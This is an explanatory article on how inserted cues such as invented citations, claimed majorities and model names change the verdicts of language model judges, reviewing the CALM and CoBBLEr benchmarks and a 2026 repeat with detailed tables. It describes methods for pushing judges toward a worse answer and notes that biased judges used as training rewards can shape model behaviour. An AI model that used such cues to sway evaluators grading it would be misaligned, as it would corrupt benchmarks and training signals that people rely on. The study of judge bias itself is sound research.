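# Authority, citation and majority cues that sway language model judges

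## Language model judges and how a cue's effect is measured

A language model judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that grades text. It receives a question, some criteria and one or more answers, usually written by other language models, and returns a verdict. Researchers and developers turned to such judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures, which count how many words an answer shares with a reference text, don't measure whether it is coherent.

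A judge's verdict should depend only on the answers. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by adding an irrelevant cue to the judge's input, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist, and counting how many verdicts change. The cue's effect is hard to measure because judges also change their verdicts when nothing is added, and because the same cue can look harmless or very damaging depending on which answer it is attached to.

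### What a judge does and who relies on it

A judge can score a single answer, say from 1 to 10, or it can read two answers to the same question and name the better one. The two methods can disagree. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges* that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4 when it grades them separately, yet not pick the first in a direct comparison. A judge may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. So its verdicts can be inconsistent even without a cue.

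Benchmarks are the most familiar use of these verdicts. A benchmark gives several models a fixed set of questions, a judge grades the answers, and the grades determine each model's score or rank. A cue that changes individual verdicts can also change the ranking if it appears more often in one model's answers than in another's.

Judges' verdicts can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, a training method that makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned a high score. Some developers use the same model as both the judge and the model being trained, and Li and colleagues warn that its biases may then accumulate. A judge that favours citations would misgrade some answers in a benchmark, but in training it would also lead the model to add citations, real or not.

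Judges also have uses that get less attention, such as picking the best of several answers before the user sees any of them and labelling data in place of paid workers. In one comparison that the survey cites, GPT-4 labelled text with 83.6% accuracy, while crowd workers reached 81.5% at best.

### Four kinds of cue

One question in the experiments below is "How far are you from Paris?" Answer A explains that an artificial intelligence has no physical location. Answer B reads "I am not sure how far I am from Paris." The dataset ranks A above B. Here are four ways to push a judge towards B without improving the answer.

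- An invented citation: after B's sentence comes a bracket with the author, year, title and page number of a book that nobody wrote.
- An expert author: a note states that a professor of geography wrote B.
- A model's name: the label "Assistant B" becomes "Claude Opus 5.5", a strong recent model, and "Assistant A" becomes "Mistral-7B", an old and weak one.
- A claimed majority: a sentence after the two answers states that 90% of people believe B is better.

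The citation and the expert are authority cues because they back the answer with someone's reputation. Researchers who study language model judges usually call the effect of a majority cue "bandwagon bias" and the effect of a name cue "compassion fade".

All four count as cues because they should not change the verdict. That assumption is easier to defend for some than for others. Citing an invented book provides no evidence for an answer, but if 90% of people really did prefer an answer, a judge asked to predict what people like might reasonably take that into account. The majority test works only because the claim is false and the experimenter attaches it to the answer that the dataset ranks lower.

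### The insertion test in CALM

The standard method is to add the cue and ask the judge again to see whether its verdict changes. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark based on this method, called CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases). It covers twelve biases, including those from citations, names and majorities.

To measure a cue's effect, an experimenter first gives a judge a prompt P = (I, Q, R1, R2), made up of an instruction I, a question Q and two answers, of which the dataset ranks R1 as better than R2. The judge picks one answer. The experimenter then makes a single change g, for example by adding a false citation to the worse answer, and sends the new prompt (I, Q, R1, g(R2)) to the same judge. The worse answer is still worse, so a judge unaffected by the cue should give the same verdict. If the two verdicts differ,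 Ye and colleagues take that as a sign of bias. No human has to grade anything, so the test is easy to run on thousands of prompts.

For most of the tests, they had the judges compare pairs of answers instead of scoring each answer alone, because they thought a judge without a reference answer struggles to score objectively and is easily swayed by context. The judges were six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5.

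CALM tests the effects of citations, names and majorities on a preference set of 439 answer pairs. It took 100 questions from each of five existing public datasets built for preference training, and kept 439 after filtering. The questions range from programming to role play, and each comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. The name test used all 439 pairs, while the citation and majority tests used only 150 of them. CALM also has a fact set of 500 questions from mathematics and school science, each with a definite right answer, which it uses to test longer wording, emotional tone and broken reasoning. GPT-4-Turbo wrote both answers to each of these questions, and both are correct, but one is clearer. CALM therefore does not show whether a citation makes a judge accept a false answer, because the rejected answers in the preference set were ranked lower but are not necessarily false,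 and the citation test was not run on the fact set.

GPT-4-Turbo generated the citations in three formats. The first imitates a book reference, with author, year, title and page. The second is a web address built from keywords in the answer. The third is a quotation attributed to a famous politician or scientist, with a year and the topic of a supposed interview.

The judge prompt affects how to read the results. It tells the judge to be impartial, to choose the answer that better follows the user's instructions, and to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must write a short explanation and then give its verdict as a letter. The prompt also tells the judge not to let the order or length of the answers influence it, and to "not favor certain names of the assistants", but it does not mention citations or majorities.

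The name test measures how much a cue still sways the judge after the prompt directly tells it to ignore the cue, while the citation and majority tests include no such instruction. If names sway a judge less than majorities do under this prompt, that instruction may be the whole reason.

### The repeat of October 2026

The models in CALM are now old. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) reran nine of CALM's twelve tests on fifteen judges in October 2026, using the same data and judge prompt. Two of the judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were also tested in CALM. Five are language models from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Running both groups on the same prompts makes it possible to see what changed in two years, though the settings differ slightly. For instance, GPT-6.1 Sol and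 Gemini 3.8 Flash cannot run without a hidden chain of thought, which the experimenters set to low effort.

The other eight are typed decision models, a new kind of system that became popular only in September 2026. They take some material and a question with a fixed list of options, and return a probability for each option without writing any text. On the Paris question, with the sentence about the 90% attached in favour of B, TypeSafe AI's model Jev returned 0.93 for A and 0.07 for B. The verdict is the option with the higher probability, and an exact tie counts as no verdict.

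Most typed decision models are language models that their developers retrained to return probabilities. Perplexity Decider and Clef are both based on Qwen3.8-27B, which also served as a judge, so they can be compared with it. These models appeal because of their price, which at the median is 37 times lower than that of the language models of 2026. Their probabilities can also show a cue's effect when the verdict stays the same, such as a drop in an answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.6. Such a drop matters when the probability is used as a reward in training.

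CALM's released data always shows the better answer first, so a judge that habitually picks the first answer would look accurate. Lukassen and colleagues therefore shuffled the order, putting the better answer first in half of the items. They also had GPT-4-Turbo write new citations with CALM's prompts, because most of those in the released file belonged to other questions, apparently through a mix-up. For a question about a bird's life cycle, the model wrote a quotation in which Nelson Mandela, in 1994, reflects on birds leaving the nest. A judge that turns away from an answer with such a quotation may be showing good sense, and the test cannot distinguish that from bias.

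Each citation appeared on the better answer in one run and on the worse answer in another, giving 450 prompts per placement (150 items in three formats). The majority cue always favoured the worse answer, with majorities of 60, 70, 80 and 90%. To control for the effect of adding any sentence, some prompts included a note that one assistant identifies as a software engineer. Every judge received 13,251 altered prompts, and each of the 972 original prompts twice.

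### Robustness rate, consistency rate and excess

The originals are sent a second time because a judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. In CALM, the six judges repeated between 85.6% and 92.5% of their verdicts on the preference set, so the least consistent judge changed about one verdict in seven without any cue.

Separating a cue's effect from the judge's variation between runs takes three verdicts: y on the original prompt, y′ on the same prompt sent again, and ŷ on the prompt with the cue.

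Robustness rate: RR = share of prompts on which ŷ = y

Consistency rate: CR = share of prompts on which y′ = y

Excess: E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

Ye and colleagues defined the first two measures and reported them side by side, but did not subtract one from the other. Lukassen and colleagues added the excess, which is the share of verdicts that change with the cue minus the share that change without it.

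They work through an example. A judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts by chance, and a cue changes 20 of 100. One would expect to see 30 changes, but there are only two possible verdicts, so a verdict that changes twice is back where it started. If chance and the cue act independently, the 100 prompts divide like this:

| Does the cue change the verdict? | Does chance change it? | Prompts | What the experimenter sees |
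|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 72 | same verdict |
| yes | no | 18 | changed verdict |
| no | yes | 8 | changed verdict |
| yes | yes | 2 | same verdict, after two changes |

The experimenter sees 18 + 8 = 26 changes in 100 with the cue and 10 in 100 on plain repetition. The robustness rate is therefore 74%, the consistency rate is 90%, and the excess is 16 in 100, a little below the cue's real effect of 20.

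If q is the share of verdicts that the cue changes and r the share that chance changes, then 1 − RR = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r, and subtracting r gives the excess, E = q(1 − 2r). With q = 0.20 and r = 0.10, E is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. This assumes that cue and chance act independently, which is generous, since both probably change verdicts where the two answers are close. Without independence, E = q − 2s, where s is the share of prompts on which both act. Either way, E cannot exceed q, so it never overstates the cue's effect, provided that chance changes verdicts no more often on the altered prompts than on a plain repetition. If an extra sentence made a judge more erratic in general, E would include that too.

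Dividing the excess by 1 − 2r would recover q exactly, but Lukassen and colleagues decided against it because the division assumes independence and amplifies the noise of the least repeatable judges. The correction would hardly matter for most of their judges. Six of the eight typed decision models repeat more than 99.7% of their verdicts on the preference set, and even for a judge that repeats only 91%, the excess is about 18% below q.

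The robustness rate alone can mislead badly because it also reflects verdicts that would have changed without the cue. The clearest case is a test that swaps the positions of the two answers. Clef changed 13.9% of its verdicts after the swap and its parent, Qwen3.8-27B, changed 14.8%, so the parent looks slightly less robust. But Clef repeats every verdict when nothing changes, so the swap caused all of its changes, and its excess is about 14 percentage points. Qwen3.8-27B changes about 9% of its verdicts on the preference set even when the input stays the same, which leaves an excess of about 6 points. The choice of measure can also reverse which group of models does better. The median typed decision model beat the median language model of 2026 in eight of eleven tests by the robustness rate, but in only three by the excess.

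An excess above zero means little on its own, because when a judge repeats itself perfectly, even a handful of changed verdicts passes a significance test. Of 88 combinations of a typed decision model and a test, 81 passed the significance test. The paper therefore reports a bias only when the whole 95% interval for the excess lies above 5 in 100. That interval is the middle 95% of the excesses computed from 10,000 random resamples of the test items. Only 43 of the 81 combinations met this standard.

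In the swap test, Clef's interval runs from 11 to 17, entirely above the margin of 5, so it counts as a bias. Qwen3.8-27B's interval runs from 2 to 10, which includes 5, so its result is "unclear". That doesn't show the judge is unbiased, because a noisy judge has wide intervals and can avoid the bias label through noise alone. The authors admit that the margin of 5 is a judgment call, and they repeat the count with margins of 2 and 10. They don't correct for the number of tests, so with fifteen judges and twelve tests I would not rely on a single narrow pass.

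### Why it matters which answer carries the cue

A judge may reward a cue by picking the answer that carries it more often, or punish the cue by picking that answer less often. Rewarding the cue does harm when it is on the worse answer, and punishing it does harm when it is on the better one.

Suppose a judge picks the better answer in 70 of 100 pairs and is biased against answers with citations. If the worse answer in each pair gets a citation, the judge might switch to the better answer in 15 of the 30 pairs it got wrong, raising its accuracy to 85%. If the better answer gets the citation instead, the judge might abandon 30 of its 70 correct picks, lowering its accuracy to 40%. The bias is the same in both tests, but an experimenter who ran only the first would have reported an improvement.

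The effect is clearest where the judge starts out nearly perfect. On the fact set, the median typed decision model picked the better answer 99% of the time. Accuracy fell to 42% when the better answer took on an emotional tone, such as anger or sadness. It rose only to 100% when the worse answer took on that tone, because the judge was already rejecting that answer almost every time.

CALM doesn't specify which answer gets the citation, and its published example puts it on the worse one. That placement is suited to detecting judges that trust citations, but not judges that distrust them. In the 2026 repeat, every judge except GPT-3.5 Turbo distrusted citations.

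In the majority and famous-name tests, Lukassen and colleagues always attached the cue to the worse answer, because both cues openly favor the answer they are attached to. This is reasonable as long as no judge turns against an answer because a majority is said to prefer it. A judge that did would change some of its wrong verdicts to right ones. The excess would count those changes as bias even though accuracy rose, so readers should check the accuracy alongside any excess from these two tests.

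## Pairs of answers with an invented citation on one

The simplest authority cue is a source in brackets at the end of an answer. Ye and colleagues took the method from Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues (2024), whose experiments, they say, showed that made-up citations can disrupt a judge's accuracy. CALM describes the effect as misplaced trust, in which a judge gives an answer more credit because an authority seems to support it. When Lukassen and colleagues repeated the test, that description fitted only GPT-3.5 Turbo.

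### Three invented sources for one answer

One question in the preference set lists the stages of a bird's life, from hatching to leaving the nest, and asks what the last step might be. The worse answer says, in one sentence, that the bird leaves its nest. Lukassen and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo invent three sources for it:

- Book: J. Barnett, *The Journey of Avian Life*, 2017, page 142, with the label "topic: bird migration and nesting behaviors".
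- Web address: a page on an ornithology site, in the folders "nesting-process" and "bird-behavior", with the name "find=nest-leaving".
- Quotation: Nelson Mandela, in a 1994 interview on "independence and growth", repeats the answer word for word and adds that it "beautifully encapsulates the essence of autonomy and growth".

The invented book is more believable than the invented Mandela quotation. The book could easily exist, and a reader would have to search a library catalogue to find out that it doesn't, whereas readers can tell that the quotation is fake without looking it up.

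Some of the sources also show signs of how they were generated. CALM's prompt gives GPT-4-Turbo a template to fill in, and the book reference includes the template's label "topic:", which ordinary bibliographies don't use. The web addresses also all have "find=" before the last keyword. A model that has read many real references might notice either sign.

CALM's prompt for quotations asked for a speaker, a year and a topic, but not quoted words. Almost all the quotations in CALM's released file contain quoted words anyway, so Lukassen and colleagues added a slot for them.

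### CALM's results from 2024

The six judges in CALM kept between 66.2% and 86.5% of their verdicts when a citation was added to an answer. The table lists these robustness rates next to the consistency rates. The excess is calculated from the two columns before it, and the last three columns split the robustness rate by type of citation.

| Judge | Robustness rate | Consistency rate | Excess (in 100) | Book | Quotation | Web address |
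|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 66.2% | 90.6% | 24.4 | 62.8% | 66.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 92.5% | 13.8 | 80.0% | 74.7% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 77.9% | 90.4% | 12.5 | 78.5% | 74.5% | 80.5% |
| GLM-4 | 79.6% | 88.4% | 8.8 | 76.5% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| Claude-3.5 | 86.5% | 91.5% | 5.0 | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.6% | 85.6% | 1.0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 85.5% |

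Claude-3.5 has the best robustness rate, but GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts changed only slightly more often with a citation than without one. It changed 15.4% of its verdicts when a citation was added and 14.4% when nothing was added, the smallest difference of any model tested.

The excess is a rough estimate because Ye and colleagues ran the citation test on 150 pairs but give one consistency rate for the whole preference set of 439, and the 150 may be easier or harder than the rest. They also published no intervals. In the 2026 repeat, which used the same number of pairs and citations, the 95% intervals for the language models extend roughly five to eight points either side of the excess. If the original intervals were about as wide, ChatGPT's excess of 24 points is clearly a real effect, while the 5 for Claude-3.5 and the 1 for GPT-4-Turbo could both be due to chance.

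Invented web addresses swayed all six judges less than invented books or quotations did. The average robustness rate was 82% with a web address, 78% with a book and 77% with a quotation. The gap is about ten points for GLM-4 but little more than one point for GPT-4-Turbo, or two pairs out of 150. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because web addresses are short and models often encounter them, but they tested neither explanation.

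### Whether the judges of 2024 trusted the citations

The robustness rate counts a changed verdict whichever way it goes, so it can't show whether a judge moved towards the cited answer or away from it. CALM's evidence that judges trust citations is a single worked example, in which the judge compares two answers to the question of whether extreme poverty has risen or fallen over recent decades. Both answers correctly say that it has fallen. Answer A also explains why many people believe the opposite, and answer B gives World Bank figures of 36.2% of the world's population in 1990 and 9.2% in 2017. GPT-3.5 Turbo first chose A as the more comprehensive answer, but chose B after it gained an invented web address about poverty reduction.

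Ye and colleagues write that the judge cited the fake reference as its justification, but the explanation they print doesn't support this. GPT-3.5 Turbo praised B for "citing specific statistics from the World Bank" and never mentioned the web address. Those statistics were in B's answer from the start. This judge changed about one verdict in ten even when its input stayed the same, so the changed verdict in this example could be chance.

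In addition, most citations in CALM's released file belong to other questions. If Ye and colleagues ran their judges on that file in 2024, the judges typically saw something like an answer about poverty followed by a reference to a book on birds, and the published rates would measure how judges react to an irrelevant source. Such a source might lend an answer less authority than a fitting one, or it might look like a mistake and count against the answer, so the direction of the error is unknown.

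The mix-up could also account for part of the web address result, because three keywords on the wrong subject are easier to overlook in a web address than a two-sentence quotation is. But the web address in the poverty example fits its question, so at least some judges saw matching sources. If the mix-up happened only when the team prepared the file for release, it didn't affect the published numbers.

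### The 2026 repeat: from reward to punishment

For both placements of the citation, Lukassen and colleagues counted how often each judge picked the cited answer before and after the citation was added. In the table below, a change of −14 means the judge picked that answer in 14 fewer pairs out of 100. Accuracy is the share of verdicts for the better answer. The last row gives medians for the eight typed decision models, and its two excess figures are calculated from the eight models' separate values.

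| Judge | Change for the cited answer: on worse | on better | Excess (in 100): on worse | on better | Accuracy: no citation | on worse | on better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +12 | +6 | 13 | 7 | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | −13 | −14 | 12 | 14 | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −36 | −32 | 32 | 29 | 59% | 94% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −19 | −36 | 14 | 31 | 71% | 90% | 35% |
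| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −14 | −39 | 9 | 35 | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −22 | −38 | 12 | 29 | 67% | 89% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −22 | −36 | 12 | 26 | 67% | 88% | 31% |
| Typed decision models (median) | −14 | −26 | 15 | 26 | 66% | 81% | 41% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo behaves as CALM describes. Adding an invented source to the worse answer pushed the model's accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing.

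GPT-4o does the opposite, and Lukassen and colleagues tested the same May 2024 version as Ye and colleagues. Its excess was 14 in CALM and 12 and 14 in the repeat, which used new citations and a different temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The simplest reading is that GPT-4o was already marking down answers with citations in 2024, and that CALM's measure couldn't reveal it. Lukassen and colleagues say that CALM "found that its LLM judges favour citations", but CALM's data can't show that.

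The change from rewarding an invented citation to penalizing it came between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both judges from 2024, and the penalty has grown since. When the better answer carried the citation, it lost 14 points with GPT-4o as judge and between 32 and 39 with the five language models of 2026. Two judges are not much evidence about 2024, though, and nobody has rerun the other four from CALM with the citation on a known side.

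The median accuracy of the 2026 language models was 67% without citations. It rose to 89% when the worse answer had an invented citation and fell to 31% when the better answer did. GPT-6.1 Sol was the extreme case. It was the least accurate of the five without citations and the most accurate, at 94%, when the worse answer had one.

The excess is smaller when the citation is on the worse answer (9 to 32) than when it is on the better one (26 to 35). Much of that gap arises because the worse answer had fewer verdicts to lose. The median judge of 2026 picked the worse answer in 33 of 100 pairs without a citation and in 11 with an invented citation on it, a loss of two thirds. The better answer fell from 67 to 31, a loss of a little over half. Calculated from the accuracies in the table, the better answer's loss was between 51 and 55% of its verdicts with each of the five judges, while the worse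 answer's ranged from 50% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 85% (GPT-6.1 Sol).

The excess also seems to understate the effect. When the citation was on the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 22 of 100 verdicts and its verdicts for that answer fell by 22 points, so practically every change went against the citation. The other four language models of 2026 show the same pattern in both placements. The excess for Qwen3.8-27B is only 12 because this judge also changes about ten verdicts in 100 when the same comparison is repeated. If chance had kept changing verdicts in both directions at that rate, some should have moved towards the cited answer, but hardly any did.

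The change in the share of verdicts doesn't have this problem, since chance changes in opposite directions cancel out. It is therefore the better guide to how much an answer loses. This matters for two results. With the citation on the worse answer, the intervals for Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 to 15) and Qwen3.8-27B (4 to 19) include the margin of 5, so both count as "unclear" under the paper's rule. But the intervals for the change in each judge's accuracy exclude zero. With the citation on the better answer, all five judges count as biased under the rule.

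Typed decision models react in the same direction, but less strongly. Clef and Perplexity Decider, the two built on Qwen3.8-27B, stay close to it, with losses of 17 and 16 points on the worse answer and 34 and 38 on the better one. Qwen3.8-27B's bias against citations seems to have survived the retraining. Clef Flash is the exception among the eight, with losses of only 6 and 3 points.

An invented citation also lowers an answer's probability when the verdict stays the same. For the median typed decision model, the probability falls by 0.12 if the citation is on the worse answer and by 0.17 if it is on the better one. For Clef, the drop on the better answer is 0.31.

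Most cues mainly change close decisions. Across most of the tests in the repeat, typed decision models changed only 3% of the verdicts they had given with a probability above 0.9. When the better answer had a citation, they changed 14% of such verdicts. Some developers save money by sending only the uncertain verdicts to a second judge, and they would miss these changes.

### Quotations, books and web addresses

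Because the repeat used matching citations, it gives a cleaner comparison of the three types than CALM does. These are median robustness rates:

| Citation | Language models of 2026: on worse | on better | Typed decision models: on worse | on better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 79% | 60% | 86% | 76% |
| Web address | 79% | 69% | 87% | 78% |
| Quotation | 77% | 59% | 81% | 65% |

Quotations disturb judges most in every column. The difference is substantial for typed decision models, which score 11 points lower with quotations than with books when the citation is on the better answer. For language models it is one or two points, or two or three pairs out of 150, which is too few to mean much. CALM found that web addresses disturb judges least. For language models, this is true only when the citation is on the better answer, where the gap to books is nine points. On the worse answer, web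 addresses and books have the same effect.

### Is it a mistake to punish an invented citation?

These effects count as bias only if the citation should make no difference. That assumption is much harder to defend now that judges mark answers down for fake sources, since an invented citation may be a good reason for a lower score. It was easier to accept when the worry was that judges would favor such answers.

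An invented source arguably makes an answer worse. The Mandela quotation is a false statement about Mandela, and the judge prompt lists accuracy among the things to consider. A user who receives the bird answer may waste time looking for the invented book, and may trust the answer less after failing to find it. If the two answers were otherwise close, it is reasonable to prefer the one without the invented source. The answers often are close, and Lukassen and colleagues point out that some of the rejected answers in the preference set may be as good as the preferred ones.

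When the verdicts are used as training rewards, punishing invented citations is also the safer error, because it discourages the model being trained from making up sources.

This defence works only if judges respond to the citation being fake. If they mark down any citation, or any odd text at the end of an answer, they would also mark down answers that cite real sources. Several results are relevant to this question, but none settles it.

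Among the language models of 2026, the median robustness rate on the better answer was 60% for books and 59% for quotations. If the judges were reacting to absurdity, a plausible book should hurt an answer much less than a quotation from Mandela about birds, so they seem to be reacting to citations in general. However, nobody has rated how plausible the individual citations are, and the leftover "topic:" label may make every book reference look fake to a model that has learned what references look like.

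Lukassen and colleagues also ran the typed decision models in a format that asks about each of the prompt's six criteria separately. An invented citation on the better answer lowered the probability by 0.14 for accuracy, helpfulness and relevance, 0.12 for creativity, 0.11 for depth and 0.10 for level of detail. A judge that had spotted the forgery might be expected to mark down only accuracy, since an invented book has no clear bearing on creativity. But these models react almost as uniformly to most other cues, so the similar drops may only mean that they don't distinguish between the criteria.

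Some of the citation effect could also be a penalty for extra text. The 2026 language models turned away from the better answer when GPT-4-Turbo padded it with redundant sentences, with an excess of 10 to 19. Those pairs came from the fact set, where the better answer is usually obvious, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 26 to 35 for citations.

The repeat used the software engineer note as its control for added text, and the note changed almost nothing for the 2026 language models (an excess of −1 to 2). But the note comes after both answers, while the citation is part of one of them. The repeat has no control inside the answer, such as a harmless remark in brackets. The preference set also contains code and role play, and a book reference after a line of role play would look out of place even if the book were real.

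Earlier work on style gives some reason to take this explanation seriously. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, an early version of GPT-4. They altered all of the top-scoring model's answers in the same way and rescored them with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

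| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording, with no synonyms or unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and irritating tone | 96% |

The judge's instructions were to assess correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. It took away almost the whole score for sarcasm and about an eighth for a factual error in every answer. Some of that difference is fair, since the sarcastic rewrite changes every line and the false fact changes only one. The heavy penalty for the short version is harder to justify, because conciseness was one of the criteria.

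If judges treated an invented source as one more factual error, these figures would predict a mild penalty. In 2026, however, the better answer lost more than half of its verdicts. Either the newer judges penalize factual errors, or at least invented sources, far more heavily than GPT-4o mini did, or they are reacting to how the answer looks. The comparison is loose, because a benchmark score against a fixed baseline differs from a verdict on a pair of similar answers. It doesn't show which explanation is right, but it makes the second hard to dismiss.

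A simple experiment could test whether a judge marks down only invented sources, which would be a useful skill, or is biased against answers that cite anything. It would add a real and relevant source, an invented source and a harmless bracketed remark to each answer in turn, and have people judge the same pairs. If the judge marked down the real source as much as the invented one, it would have this bias, and a benchmark built on it would favour models that leave out their sources.

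Lukassen and colleagues tested no real citations, and they say that only a test with real ones can show whether the judges are wrong to turn away from a cited answer. Until someone runs that test, the figures for citations on the better answer show how strongly judges react, but not how much of that reaction is an error.

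## Pairs of answers with a claim that most people prefer one

A claim that most people prefer one answer changed more verdicts than an invented citation did for four of the six judges that Ye and colleagues tested in 2024. The language models of 2026 mostly keep their verdicts when given such a claim, but two typed decision models made from one of them change about a quarter of their verdicts.

### CoBBLEr, an early test

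*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of a claim that most people prefer one answer on sixteen judges, from small open models such as Koala up to GPT-4. Its benchmark, CoBBLEr, covers six biases. The sixteen models answered 50 questions, and then each model compared the answers in pairs and picked the more coherent one. The labels "System Star" and "System Square" hid which model wrote each answer, and every pair appeared in both orders.

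For the majority test, they added a made-up statistic after the instruction, such as "85% believe that System Star is better", and counted a judge as influenced if it picked the named answer. For the name test, they replaced the neutral labels with the models' real names, such as Alpaca and Vicuna, and checked whether the judge made the same choice. They called the effect of real names "compassion fade", a psychology term for people feeling less empathy as the number of identifiable individuals grows. The term fits model names only loosely, but Ye and colleagues kept it.

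About 40% of all comparisons showed signs of bias. That figure averages over six tests, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the majority sentence or of the names.

The baseline for the majority test is also doubtful. Koo and colleagues expected an unbiased judge to pick the named answer about 25% of the time, which is the rate for random picking if the named answer has to win in both orders. But a judge with a firm preference in every pair would pick the same answer in both orders. If the sentence named each answer equally often, the named answer would win both times in about half the pairs, so a judge that ignored the sentence would still look biased. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each verdict with the same judge's verdict on the unaltered prompt.

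In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), other researchers later reran all six CoBBLEr tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mainly to try out remedies. They collected 12,000 verdicts per bias, covering 50 questions and all 120 possible pairs of sixteen models, with each pair shown in both orders.

### The judges of 2024

The table gives CALM's robustness rates under a claimed majority, with the excess calculated as before and the excess for invented citations alongside.

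| Judge | Robustness rate | Consistency rate | Excess, majority (in 100) | Excess, citation (in 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5 | 61.0% | 91.5% | 30.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 63.8% | 85.6% | 21.8 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 68.8% | 90.6% | 21.8 | 24.4 |
| GLM-4 | 69.0% | 88.4% | 19.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 71.0% | 90.4% | 19.4 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 92.5% | 13.4 | 13.8 |

Claude-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo reacted least to citations, but Claude-3.5 reacted most to a majority, and GPT-4-Turbo tied for second. A judge that reacts little to one cue can therefore react strongly to the other. The majority figures are rough for the same reasons as the citation figures, but even the smallest excess among them, 13 in 100, is probably too large to be chance.

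Ye and colleagues also varied the size of the claimed majority and concluded that it did not significantly affect the robustness rate. Popular opinion influenced Claude-3.5 more than GPT-4o, which stayed steady.

### The judges of 2026

Lukassen and colleagues ran the majority test on all 439 pairs with four majority sizes. Because the claimed majority always prefers the worse answer, every extra verdict for that answer lowers accuracy. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

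| Judge | Excess (in 100), with 95% interval | Extra verdicts for the backed answer (in 100) | Accuracy without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 (11 to 18) | +17 | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 3 (1 to 5) | 0 | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 (0 to 2) | +1 | 76% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 (4 to 9) | +8 | 80% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 (4 to 7) | +7 | 80% | 73% |
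| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 (3 to 9) | +9 | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 (1 to 6) | +5 | 72% | 67% |

None of the five language models of 2026 counts as biased at the margin of 5, but only GPT-6.1 Sol ignores the claim that most people prefer one answer. With a margin of 2, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B would all count as biased, and each loses between 7 and 9 points of accuracy.

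The software engineer note sits in the same place as the majority sentence but barely changed these judges' results, so added text alone doesn't explain these losses.

A majority claim still has a far smaller effect than an invented citation. GPT-6.1 Sol, the judge most affected by a citation on the worse answer, is the least affected by a majority claim. The size of the effect may also depend on the questions, since Wang and colleagues (2025) measured larger majority effects in the experiments covered in the next section.

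### Does the size of the majority matter?

The repeat only partly supports CALM's claim that it doesn't. These are median robustness rates:

| Claimed majority | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models of 2026 | 93% | 91% | 89% | 89% |
| Typed decision models | 87% | 86% | 83% | 80% |

The language models' median consistency rate on these pairs is 96%, so chance accounts for about four changed verdicts in 100. Beyond those, the cue changes roughly 3 verdicts in 100 at a claimed majority of 60% and 7 in 100 at 90%. The four-point drop therefore means that the cue's effect about doubles, though this is approximate because the figures are differences between medians.

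A larger claimed majority clearly sways GPT-3.5 Turbo more, lowering its robustness rate from 86% to 75%, although this model was also a judge in CALM. GPT-4o's rate barely changes (93% to 92%), as in CALM. All eight typed decision models change more verdicts when the claimed majority is 90% than when it is 60%.

Most of these judges give more weight to a claim that 90% of people prefer an answer than to a claim that 60% do, as a judge would if it treated the claim as evidence about what people like. A judge that followed any instruction-like sentence naming a winner would give both claims the same weight.

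### Why GPT-4o's result changed

GPT-4o's excess under a claimed majority was about 13 in CALM and 3 in the repeat, although both teams used the same version of the model. In the repeat, about as many verdicts moved away from the backed answer as moved to it. Four differences between the experiments could explain the gap between the two results.

Temperature is the easiest explanation to rule out. Ye and colleagues ran their judges at 0.7, and Lukassen and colleagues ran GPT-4o at 0. A higher temperature makes verdicts less repeatable, but the excess is what remains after subtracting the changes this causes. GPT-4o's excess also hardly differed between the two citation tests, which used different temperatures.

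The number of items alone doesn't explain the gap either. With a robustness rate of around 90%, a random draw of 150 pairs would move the rate by about five points either way, which isn't enough to turn 3 into 13. But we don't know which 150 pairs Ye and colleagues used, and the choice could matter if they weren't random. In the repeat, typed decision models changed their verdicts most often on pairs where GPT-4 had written one answer and GPT-4-Turbo the other, and least often on pairs of code. A sample drawn mainly from the first kind would make any judge look easier to sway.

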